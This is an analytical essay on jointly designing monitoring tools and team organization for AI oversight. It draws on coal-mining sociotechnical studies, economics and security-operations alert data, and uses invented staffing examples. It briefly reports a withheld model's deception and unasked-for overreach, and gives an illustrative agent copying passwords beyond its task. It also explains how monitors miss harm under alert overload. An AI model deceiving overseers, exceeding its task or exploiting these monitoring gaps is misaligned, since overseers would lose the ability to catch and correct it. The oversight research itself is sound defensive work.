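# Designing technical safeguards and work organization together for AI oversight teams

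## What AI oversight teams do and what designing tools and work together means

An AI oversight team is a group of people, often helped by software, whose job is to monitor, test or approve an AI system and who have the power to intervene in it. Laboratories that build AI models have such teams, and a hospital that uses software to read brain scans may have one too, even if nobody there calls it that. Every such team has tools, such as detectors, dashboards and stop buttons, and a way of organizing work, including shifts, job descriptions, managers and deadlines. An organization can choose the two separately by building the best tools it can afford and then finding people to run them. Researchers in a tradition that began in British coal mines argue that this is a mistake, because the best choice of each depends on the other. It is less clear whether this is also true of AI oversight.

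### Monitoring, red-teaming and approval

Monitoring means watching a running system for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (tokens are the word fragments in which a model produces text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing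 power as the monitored models use. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response.

SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported on an earlier OpenAI monitor that covered the company's internal coding agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of these agents' work sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, which two internal teams reviewed. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI red-teaming its own systems, which means testing them by trying to make them behave harmfully. Such an exercise tests the agents, but also whether the monitor detects harmful behavior and whether people respond to its alerts.

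Approval can be narrow or broad in scope. In the narrow kind, a person approves a single action, and the request for that approval is called a permission prompt. When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the system would ask permission before "actions of consequence". *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, quotes this promise as a typical case of making the user responsible for safety.

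Other approvals cover a whole model. On September 28, 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the reasons that the company's head of safety systems gave: high levels of deception, and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Release decisions have their own chain of roles. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.)

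### The technical side, the social side and joint optimization

The technical side of an oversight team is its technical safeguards, meaning the tools and automatic checks that detect, block or display harmful AI behaviour. The social side is its work organization, which covers staffing, hours, roles, authority, training, incentives and teamwork. Laboratories already make this distinction in their documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which outlines the evidence a laboratory should assemble before it continues a training run, has separate headings for technical safeguards and operational guidelines.

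In OpenAI's monitoring, the detectors are the technical side and the 30-minute rule is the social side. The rule only makes sense if the detectors raise few false alarms. Pausing whenever in doubt disrupts little research at two false alarms a month, but at fifty a day it would bring research to a halt, or perhaps people would learn to find quick reasons to dismiss alerts as false.

Joint optimization means choosing tools and work organization together for the best overall result, rather than optimizing each separately. The designer compares combinations of a detector, its threshold, the number of reviewers, and their authority to stop things. The best combination may include parts that would not be the best choice on their own. Consulting staff about a finished tool is a good idea, but it isn't joint optimization, because the tool's design is already settled.

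### A layer that watches another layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that covers both technical safeguards and work organization. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in the organization. A colleague who happens to notice an error does not count.

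*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws the boundary differently, reserving "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and using "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. Under these definitions, red-teaming before release is oversight, but it prevents nothing until someone acts on the findings through a control. The need to act on findings also applies under the wider definition, which suits oversight teams better because the same people may respond to live alerts and review old logs.

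Gaube and colleagues separate two layers. The task layer consists of the task that the AI system does or assists, the system itself, any people who use it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer monitors the task layer and can act on it. It has the same kinds of parts: a task (reducing risk), technology, personnel and organization.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The software, the doctors who read its flags and the clinical protocols make up the task layer. The oversight layer includes a program that flags possible misdiagnoses, a senior radiologist who audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance. It also includes the hours the hospital sets aside for reviewing outputs and the channel a frontline radiologist uses to reach the senior one. Gaube and colleagues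 mark the technology as optional, but not the personnel.

One oversight layer often isn't enough, and they argue for at least three:

- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects the software's report on one patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organization, for instance by retraining a model whose accuracy has slipped.
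- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining on the evidence of patient reports.

One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who overrides a report and then tells the developers about a series of similar errors works in the task layer and in real-time oversight, and also starts systemic oversight.

At every layer, people repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues list ways this loop can fail. The right information may be missing, unnoticed or misread. An overseer who reads it correctly may lack the authority, skill or will to act, and the available intervention may be too slow or too expensive. Most of these problems are partly technical and partly organizational. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar that led to the framework,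 Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name "causal power" as one condition of effective oversight. A stop button gives overseers this power only if their managers will let them press it. Passi and Singh, who studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Under the framework, oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, regardless of how many alerts the team closes or approvals it signs. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each harder than the last. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which people find the bad outputs among the good ones and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which people override errors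 and leave correct outputs alone well enough that people and AI together do better than either would separately. Harm that overseers cause by overriding a correct output therefore counts against them.

This standard is hard to apply when serious harm is rare, because a year without incidents may reflect either a good team or good luck. It helps somewhat to use seeded cases, which are known harmful examples planted in the workflow to measure whether reviewers catch them.

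Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight requires "the integrative design of human, technological, and organisational factors", and cite earlier work in support. Their own trial consisted of filling in a documentation template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, to test whether the template was practical. The hiring case exposed a risk that the division of responsibility between two designated overseers would become unclear. The trial did not compare harm under different designs, so the framework does not settle whether joint design works.

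### Gates and switches

People often describe oversight as having a "human in the loop", a phrase with several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three: in aviation the human must prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses become training data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial metaphor with the causal question of what happens if the person does nothing.

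A person's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce an output without them. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate and reserve the term "human in the loop" for it. The role is corrective if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them from outside. They compare this role to a switch and call it "human on the loop". An older scale of automation places the two one step apart. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The two screens might look almost identical, but only the level 6 system acts when the human doesn't respond.

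A mandatory sign-off is thus a gate in the causal sense, however routine it has become, because nothing comes out without the click. But if the reviewer approves everything, the output is the same as it would be with no reviewer, only later. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without judgement does not qualify, and a well-prepared person with a veto may offer better protection. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

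Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always corrective. This would exclude permission prompts and release approvals, since both are gates. That seems too strict. OpenAI used a gate when it declined to release Astra, and that surely counts for something if the standard is reduced harm. Baum and Laux do accept that one person can hold both roles, and that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of "the process". The practical test for both gates and switches is whether the person would stop a harmful case if one arrived.

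Someone who holds both roles, though, is part of the system they are supposed to oversee, because the work depends on their approval to continue. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. They propose changing the organization by adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and changing the tool so that it shows where the person's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. They concede that neither change removes the tension between the two roles.

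Correction can also happen at different times. A person at a dashboard corrects the system as it runs, an auditor of weekly logs corrects its future behaviour, and someone who sets an agent's permissions limits in advance what it can do. Baum and Laux suggest that setting permissions may still work for agents that act too fast and too opaquely for live monitoring or log audits.

### A weak claim and a strong one

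Few people would dispute the weak claim that organization matters because exhausted or untrained reviewers miss things. This claim gives managers a reason to hire and train, but doesn't give engineers a reason to change a threshold. If the benefits of better tools and better organization didn't depend on each other, two departments could each perfect one without consulting the other and still achieve the best available result.

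The strong claim is that the best technical setting depends on the organization. In an invented example, a monitor, which is software that scores an AI system's behaviour and raises alerts, has two settings. The strict setting flags 60% of harmful runs and raises 4 alerts a day. The sensitive setting flags 90% and raises 40 alerts a day. A small team can investigate 5 alerts a day and a large team 40. Assume that investigations always reach the right answer, that a team with too many alerts picks among them at random, and that unread alerts have no effect. The small team on the sensitive setting then stops 0.9 × 5/40 of the harmful runs, or about 11%.

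| Share of harmful runs stopped | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | 60% | 11% |
| Large team | 60% | 90% |

No setting is best for both teams. Suppose an organization started with the small team and the strict setting and tried one change at a time. Changing only the setting would make results much worse, and adding only staff would not improve them. The organization would reject both changes, although together they raise the share of harmful runs stopped from 60% to 90%. Work rules matter as well as headcount. If every unread alert led to a pause, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the small team could also stop 90% of harmful runs, but there would be about 35 pauses a day, perhaps nearly all of them needless.

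The table shows complementarity, which means that changing one part helps more when another part changes too. Complementarity alone doesn't quite establish the strong claim. If the sensitive setting gained 5 points with the small team and 30 with the large one, the two changes would be complements. But the sensitive setting would be right for both teams, so the engineer could still choose it without asking about staffing.

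The invented numbers can show only that the strong claim makes sense. Real oversight may look like the table in some jobs and like the two separate departments in others. The sections below test both claims. A study that changes the work and measures the outcome can support the weak claim, but the strong claim needs a comparison that varies the tool and the work together, or at least a model that includes both.

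## What research on technology and work organization found

Joint optimization began as a response to problems in Britain's newly nationalized coal industry. In 1949 the industry was adding machinery, but its productivity wasn't rising to match. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five, as Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). In 1951 Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a Tavistock researcher and former miner, published a paper on how the machinery had affected the groups that used it. The tradition they founded treats a workplace as a socio-technical system, in which results depend on how well the equipment and the social arrangements fit each other.

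### What the longwall did to work groups

A coal face is the exposed wall of coal that miners work. Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug a short face and did all the tasks itself. Conveyors let mines open a single face 80 yards long or more, called a longwall, and divide the work into a cycle of three shifts. The first shift cut under the coal and broke it with explosives. The second shovelled it onto the conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward for the next cycle.

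Trist and Bamforth described the social harm this change caused. As Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* summarizes their account, the longwall method spread miners over long distances and several shifts, so no person or team could see the whole task. Groups fought and blamed one another, and morale suffered. Managers could no longer observe the entire operation either, so the mines added layers of supervision.

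Bamforth had also found an alternative on a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In a new seam there, the Haighmoor, better roof control made short faces possible, and the miners had proposed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Trist remembered low absence, few accidents and high output. The coal board's regional managers feared losing control to such groups, so they did not want the attention and stopped the research. Van Eijnatten writes, in a handbook chapter on the tradition's history, that the mine's management agreed only to a heavily censored version of the paper. The tradition's founding text is therefore guarded about the remedy, though it describes the damage in detail.

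The managers also raised the serious objection that self-managing groups might suit short faces but would never work on long ones. The Haighmoor differed from an ordinary longwall in its layout as well as its organization.

### Two longwalls in one seam

Only evidence from a longwall could answer that objection, and the Tavistock researchers found a suitable one in north-west Durham. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from two chapters of their 1963 book, compares two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both used the same cutting technology, similar haulage and the same set of jobs.

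The conventional face had 14 separate groups. Each did one main task and had its own paynote, the wage account that its members shared. On the composite face, all the men belonged to one team and split one paynote equally. They each had several skills and rotated between tasks and shifts by rules they made themselves.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers per cycle | 38 | 41 |
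| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the face first lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Tons per worker per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Trist and colleagues attribute the gap to the work each group made for the next. On the conventional face, the mine paid the cutters by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. It paid the fillers by the ton, so they set roof supports without much thought for the pullers, who had to remove the supports and move the conveyor. The face team spent 32% of its time on work outside the planned cycle. Unavoidable causes accounted for 7 percentage points, and work that one group had made for another accounted for the other 25. Nobody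 objected much, because the mine paid for the extra work too.

On the composite face, a man who left a mess might have to deal with it the following week, and 42% of possible earnings depended on output. When a group finished its task early, it started the next one. The composite face was ahead of schedule in 22% of cycles, while the conventional face never was, because the next task there was someone else's job.

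Supervisors' jobs changed as well. Pay negotiations covered 170 separate items on the conventional face and seven on the composite face. With much less bargaining to do, first-line supervisors on the composite face spent more time on safety and planning ahead, although some felt at first that their jobs had disappeared. The managers of the conventional face had not noticed a problem. They had recommended the seam to the researchers as "very normal and well established", and when they saw the findings, they tried to dismiss them as a special case.

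The size of the effect is hard to estimate. The composite face produced about 51% more coal per worker, but its coal was thicker (26 inches against 21) and its haulage caused fewer interruptions. It also had more stone mixed in with the coal. With full allowance for the haulage, the conventional face reached 78% of its potential instead of 67%, which cuts the composite advantage to about 22%. In 1981 Trist wrote that composite output had been 25% higher than on a face "similar in every respect" except work organization, and Van Eijnatten repeats the figure, but the earlier account doesn't support that description. Pay also differed, so the effect of rotation can't be separated from that of the shared bonus. Trist and colleagues say that comparing one face of each kind shows the direction of the effect but perhaps not its magnitude, and they expect the best conventional faces to beat the worst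 composite ones.

Trist and colleagues then made a closer comparison, between the composite team and a neighbouring team in the same pit with the same machinery, haulage and pay agreement. Men in the composite team rotated between tasks, while men in the neighbouring team tended to stay with one task and one place. Over 20 months both teams produced about 5.3 tons per worker per shift, and the composite team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. The larger difference was in how they coped with strain. When the load on each man rose steeply in the last five months, one-day absences doubled in the neighbouring team but did not change in the composite team, where men took turns in the worst places. The composite team also let two or three shifts share the job of making up a delay, while in the neighbouring team each shift tried to clear the whole delay before handing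 over. Trist and colleagues call this result unequivocal. Two teams are too few to establish that, but pay doesn't explain the difference, since both teams had the same agreement.

### What the coal studies leave open

In both Durham comparisons, the machinery stayed the same and the organization varied. The comparisons support the weaker claim that organization matters, and they refute the coal board's view that self-managing groups could not run a longwall. They don't show that the best organization depends on the technology.

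If anything, the wider mining record makes it harder to believe that technology and work organization must be designed together. Miners had worked in self-managing groups when coal was dug by hand, and Trist reports good results from such groups on the Haighmoor's short faces, on longwalls, with a continuous-mining system in the English Midlands, and in an American mine with a very different layout. If one kind of organization works best with every technology, a manager can adopt it without consulting the engineers.

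The figures for the conventional face hint at the opposite. Hewers and stonemen, whose tasks were mostly independent of everyone else's, spent only 16% and 8% of their time outside the cycle. Fillers spent 37%, and the pullers, who came after them, spent 62%. Splitting the workforce into separate groups seems to have taken the most time away from the cycle where the machinery tied one group's work to another's. The pattern isn't clean (the cutters' figure was 45%, largely because their task didn't fill a shift), but it fits with Trist and colleagues recommending composite working on the condition that tasks depend on each other and group members can exchange them.

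The Midlands case is the one where tools and work organization changed together. A manager there combined a new method of continuous mining, and later a new cutting machine, with groups of 20 to 25 multiskilled men who received the same daily wage. Trist describes productivity as unusually high. A new regional chairman then judged the whole scheme as a trial of the machine, decided that a rival machine was more promising, and ended the project. His decision shows how easily people can credit or blame the most visible part of a combined change for the result. The union negotiated special pay for operators of new equipment, which split the groups, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

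### What the reviews found

By the 1970s, companies in many countries were running projects in this tradition, for which Cherns had written design principles. Pasmore and colleagues reviewed 134 such experiments in 1982, but two later accounts of their findings conflict. Kochan, Helper and colleagues (2020) write in *Interdependence of Technology and Work Systems* that the projects succeeded most when they combined technological change with work redesign. Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022) write in *Humanizing work in the digital age* that 53% of the experiments used autonomous groups, only 16% changed the technology, and the evidence suggested that those with technical change were the least successful.

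Guest and colleagues' less favourable account is more believable because they give the counts, which imply about 21 experiments with technical change, while Kochan and colleagues state their conclusion in a single sentence without figures. Beekun's 1989 meta-analysis of 17 studies also supports the less favourable account, with smaller productivity gains where the technology changed too.

This is awkward for a tradition whose central idea is joint optimization. Guest and colleagues blame the people who ran the projects, mostly social scientists who knew how to redesign a work group but not a machine. The result was too often "social but not technical optimization". They describe the redesign of Volvo's car plants, which engineers led, as a better balance. However, Volvo later closed its two best-known plants when demand for its cars became volatile. Another possible reason is that new equipment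 usually takes time to run well, so a short study may measure only the disruption. Companies may also buy new equipment when they are already in trouble.

Changing technology and work organization at the same time isn't the same as fitting them to each other, so a project that changed both and failed is weak evidence about joint design. But if defenders of joint design diagnose a bad fit only after a project has failed, no result could ever count against the theory. A fair test would require researchers to state beforehand which tool suits which organization and why.

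In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978), Kelly re-examined the theory's case studies and found two streams of thought where others had seen a single school. He also argued that the autonomy of autonomous groups was limited and served particular economic objectives. The Durham record partly supports him. The miners decided who would do each job, but management decided which jobs needed doing, and the timetable for winding coal up the shaft determined which shift did which task.

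Self-managing groups were also hard to keep going. The Tavistock researchers had helped introduce them in Indian weaving mills in the 1950s. A follow-up in 1970 found them intact in one of four mills, weaker in two and gone from the fourth, according to Guest and colleagues. Trist adds that in the sheds where the practice declined, training had lapsed and new middle managers knew little about how the system had started. An organization that designs tools and work together has to deliberately maintain the work arrangements, or it will be left with only the tools.

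### The formal version

Economists later gave the central idea a precise form. Kochan and colleagues credit Paul Milgrom and co-authors, who called it complementarity. Let V(t, s) be the value of the result with tools t and work organization s, each of which may be old or new. Tools and work are complements if

V(new, new) − V(old, new) > V(new, old) − V(old, old)

The left side is the gain from new tools when the work is already new. The right side is the gain from the same tools when the work is still old. Some invented values show what can follow:

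| | Old work | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 10 | 9 |
| New tools | 8 | 15 |

New tools lower the result by 2 (from 10 to 8) under the old work organization but raise it by 6 (from 9 to 15) under the new one. Since 6 is greater than −2, the inequality holds. It also holds with the roles swapped, since the new work organization lowers the result by 1 with the old tools and raises it by 7 with the new ones. The difference is 8 either way, and the effect of making both changes exceeds the sum of their separate effects by this amount.

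As with the invented monitor, an organization that tries one change at a time will see each change fail and stay at 10, when it could have reached 15 by making both together.

Complementarity doesn't always create this trap. If new tools alone gave 11, new work organization alone gave 12, and both together gave 15, the inequality would still hold, because new tools would add 3 with the new work organization and only 1 without it. But an organization could make the changes one at a time, in either order, and still reach the best combination.

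To test the claim, a study has to estimate all four values in the formula, or at least the two differences. The Durham comparisons estimated only the gain from new work organization with the newer machinery, which is 7 in the table. Pasmore's and Beekun's reviews compared projects that changed only the work with projects that changed both the work and the technology. These score 9 and 15 in the table, but the reviews found better results when only the work changed, so the projects they covered don't match this example.

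### Cars, steel and computers

The car industry offers something close to the missing comparisons. In the 1980s, General Motors roughly combined new tools with the old way of organizing work. Kochan and colleagues report that it spent about $50 billion on advanced technology for its plants during the decade and was still the highest-cost car maker in America at the end of it. Robots often stood idle or under repair, and in some cases the company moved them off the line so that workers could do the job by hand.

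NUMMI, a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, changed how work was organized at a car plant in Fremont, California, but added little technology. General Motors had closed the plant, which had a reputation for some of the worst productivity, quality and labour relations in the company. NUMMI reopened it under Toyota's management with the same union leaders and largely the same workforce. Within two years, the plant had the highest productivity and quality of any American car plant.

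Together, these two cases are strong evidence against buying robots without changing how work is organized. They are weaker evidence for designing the two together, because the new organization at Fremont brought large gains without much new equipment. The industry looks more like the example in which a company can safely change the work organization first. Technology and work organization are also hard to separate here, because Toyota's system included small stocks and quality checks on the production line, which are partly technical and partly a matter of who does what.

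In a study of car plants around the world published in 1995, MacDuffie and colleagues measured automation, production methods, work organization and personnel practices, and estimated their separate and joint effects on productivity and quality. According to Kochan and colleagues' summary, the best results came from plants that combined flexible automation with flexible work and supportive personnel practices, not from the most automated plants, and the advantage came from the joint effect of these elements. Of the manufacturing studies, this one comes closest to what the formula requires.

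The study of steel finishing lines by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) is often cited alongside research on technology and work organization. It also found that a combination of practices outperformed the individual practices. But the practices it studied were all personnel practices, so a manager could apply its findings without changing any equipment.

Research on information technology used data on many more firms. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) found that large American companies that invested in both computers and new work practices were more productive than those that invested in only one. Caroli and Van Reenen (2001) found similar results in Britain and France. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) combined measures of management practice with detailed data on technology. According to Kochan and colleagues, that study found that information technology raised productivity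 only in firms with excellent people management, such as careful hiring and promotion on merit. In the formula, the left side was positive and the right side was about zero.

These findings have two weaknesses as a guide to design. First, the researchers observed companies that had chosen their own computers and practices, and a company with good managers may also have chosen better software and trained people to use it. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The second weakness matters more for the strong claim. If good people management raises the return on every kind of computer system, a company needs both good management and good computers, but separate departments can supply them.

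### Who should deal with a fault

Wall and colleagues (1990) studied a narrower question that is closer to oversight. They examined what happened when factory operators gained authority to deal with faults in their own machines instead of leaving them to specialists. The change helped most where the faults were unpredictable.

The explanation is probably simple. If a machine fails in the same few ways, specialists can prepare for those faults, and little is lost by calling one. An unexpected fault holds up production until someone understands it, and the operator who has been watching the machine all day may be the quickest to do so. The value of giving operators authority therefore depends on how predictable the machine's faults are. This is the kind of interaction the formula describes, and a manager can use it to decide where to delegate first. Even so, a change that helps more on some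 machines than on others may still be worth making on all of them. Supporting the strong claim would require evidence that operators did better without the authority on some machines.

### From output to rare harms

Nearly all of these studies measured output or quality. Coal mines measure their output every day, so anyone who compares a bad arrangement with a better one can see the difference within weeks. An oversight team's results are harder to measure because its job is to prevent harm, and serious cases may be rare.

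Suppose that one arrangement catches 60% of harmful cases and another catches 90%, as the two workable arrangements of the invented monitor did. By a standard sample-size calculation, a researcher needs about 32 harmful cases under each to tell them apart at the usual thresholds (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A team that sees two such cases a year would need 16 years per arrangement, and a test of complementarity has four arrangements. Seeded cases can provide enough cases, but they measure only whether reviewers catch the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

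The mining research includes some evidence on safety. Miners on the conventional face in Durham missed 6.8% of possible shifts because of accidents, compared with 3.2% on the composite face. Trist reports that self-managing groups in the American mine improved safety as well as productivity, and that the union took part for the sake of safety. But accidents in these mines were far more common than serious harm from AI is likely to be in most workplaces. They also happened to the miners themselves, whereas an overseer who misses a harmful action may never hear about it.

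Removing the boundaries between groups, as composite working did, may be harmful if an oversight team copies it directly. In Durham this helped, and everyone shared one task and one output bonus. But oversight often needs a boundary between the reviewers and the team that builds the system. Reviewers who rotate among themselves could gain the relief and wider knowledge that the rotating miners had. If they also rotate into the building team, or share a bonus for shipping the system on time, they acquire the conflict of interest that Baum and Laux warn about.

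The diagnosis of made work, the extra work one group creates for another, applies to AI oversight better than the remedy does. The cutters in Durham met their own target but left the fillers with extra digging, and no manager saw the full effect because each group's figures looked normal. Engineers who build a monitor can cause a similar problem if the organization judges them by the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor flags. They can raise that share by making the monitor more sensitive, which leaves the reviewers on the next shift with more false alarms.

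## Monitoring: how alert thresholds and staffing depend on each other

A monitor raises an alert when a session's score passes a threshold. In the earlier example of the strict and sensitive settings, the best threshold depended on how many alerts the team could investigate, and every investigation reached the correct answer. Real reviewers are likely to miss more when they have less time for each alert, so the threshold also affects their accuracy. Monitoring is probably the part of oversight where this dependence is easiest to write down.

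### From behaviour to intervention

Suppose an agent working on a company's servers copies a file of passwords that its task doesn't require. The monitor reads the session's log and scores it 0.83 out of 1. The threshold is 0.8, so the session becomes an alert and joins a queue. Some time later a reviewer opens it, reads the log and has to recognize that the copying was wrong. If she does, she suspends the agent and has the passwords changed, which helps only if nobody has used them yet. (A permission prompt follows a similar path, except that the agent waits for the answer.)

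The case can slip through at each step, so the chances multiply:

harms stopped = harmful cases × chance flagged × chance recognized on review × chance stopped in time

Engineers control the chance of flagging. Managers seem to control the other two chances, through training, staffing and shifts. If that were all, each department could improve its own part of the product without asking the other. Review time is what connects them:

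minutes per alert = reviewers × minutes each reviewer has ÷ number of alerts

When engineers lower the alert threshold, the system is more likely to flag a harmful case, but it also produces more alerts. With the same number of reviewers, each alert gets less time, and reviewers miss more of the harmful cases they see. If reviewers don't speed up, they stay accurate, but the queue grows and they reach more of the harmful cases too late.

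### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. Ten reviewers with 360 minutes each divide their 3,600 minutes evenly among the alerts. The chance that a reviewer recognizes a harmful session after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/3). This is 63% after three minutes and 86% after six, and it never reaches 100%. In this example, reviewers stop every harm they recognize.

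| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 500 (0.5%) | 2,999 (3%) |
| Alerts a day | 516 | 3,018 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Minutes per alert | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Chance of recognition | 90% | 33% |
| Harms stopped a day | 14.4 | 6.2 |

Engineers who judge the monitor by the share of harmful sessions it flags will choose setting B, and the company will stop fewer than half as many harms as it would have with setting A.

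Most alerts are false under both settings, even though A flags only one harmless session in 200. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is only one in 5,000, so even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alerts than real ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Stefan Axelsson with formalizing this problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000. For half of A's alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless session in 6,250.

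Setting B overtakes setting A at about 47 reviewers. A can never stop more than 16 harms a day, however many people review its alerts, while B can approach 19. But 47 reviewers on B would stop fewer than two more harms a day than ten reviewers on A, so the company might do better to spend the 37 extra salaries on a more accurate monitor.

The result depends heavily on the assumed recognition curve. The next table replaces the 3 in the formula with other values, where a higher value means harmful sessions take longer to recognize.

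| Minutes to reach 63% recognition | Harms stopped by A, ten reviewers | Harms stopped by B, ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for B to overtake A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 16 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 47 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 155 |

If half a minute is enough, B is the right setting for the existing team. The shape of the curve also matters. Suppose reviewers need two minutes to open the log and find their place before they can recognize anything. Setting A then stops 13.0 harms, and B stops none if the reviewers divide their time evenly. Their best option under B would be to spend about five minutes on each of some 730 randomly chosen alerts and leave the rest unread, which would stop 2.9 harms. A team could estimate its own curve by giving reviewers similar planted sessions under different time limits.

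Ranking the alerts by score can make B's extra alerts useful at about 14 reviewers instead of 47. Suppose every session A flags scores higher than those only B flags. B's queue then consists of A's 516 alerts followed by about 2,500 weaker ones, of which three are real. Ten reviewers do best by reviewing only the top 516, which gives the same result as A. With about 14 reviewers, each of the top alerts gets nearly ten minutes, at which point an extra minute is more useful on the weaker alerts.

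A ranked queue therefore lets engineers build the monitor without knowing how many people will staff it. This is an exception to the strong claim, but it depends on a work rule that lets reviewers leave alerts unread. The survey of alert screening counts a high "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, as a sign of alert fatigue. If managers set a target of zero for that rate, reviewers will spread their time over all 3,018 alerts, and the ranking will achieve little.

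### Alert queues in security operations centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's computer network for attacks, follow the same chain of steps as AI oversight teams and have kept records for longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the nine-person centre of an American supercomputing institute. The centre received about 134,700 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. In the later period, a router automatically blocked the addresses behind 45% of the alerts, leaving roughly 13,800 a day for people. If all nine had each spent six hours on alerts every day of the year, they would have had about 14 seconds for each alert.

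Only 1,114 of the later alerts (0.01%) came from successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event that had an acceptable explanation. Yang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the rest. Even 0.01% probably overstates how common successful attacks are, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts. The share of false alarms also depends on how much filtering comes first. According to Arctic Wolf figures reported by SC Media, 71% of the alerts that the security firm's customers received were false alarms.

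The November break-in illustrates the last term of the formula. The attacker got into a server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert followed at 3:44, but an analyst didn't recognize the attack and cut the server off until 7:11. By then the attacker had used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords over more than 5,000 connections. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer people at night. Across two decades of incident reports, more attacks began outside working hours than within them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays. A more sensitive monitor would have done little on the night of November 10, because the first alert came only two minutes after the break-in, but another analyst on the night shift might have helped.

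Staffing can't prevent every missed attack, however. Four of the 11 successful attacks during the years with alert data were undetectable from the network alerts, so no number of reviewers could have found them in the alert queue.

Some technical improvements help at any staffing level, so engineers can make them without asking about staffing. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how the design of detection rules affects analysts' workload, found that rules cause much more unnecessary work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying better design principles at a working centre reduced workload without reducing coverage. But the study also found that rules matching more general signs of malicious behaviour, which practitioners believe catch more attacks, create more work. For those rules, the team still has to choose between A and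 B.

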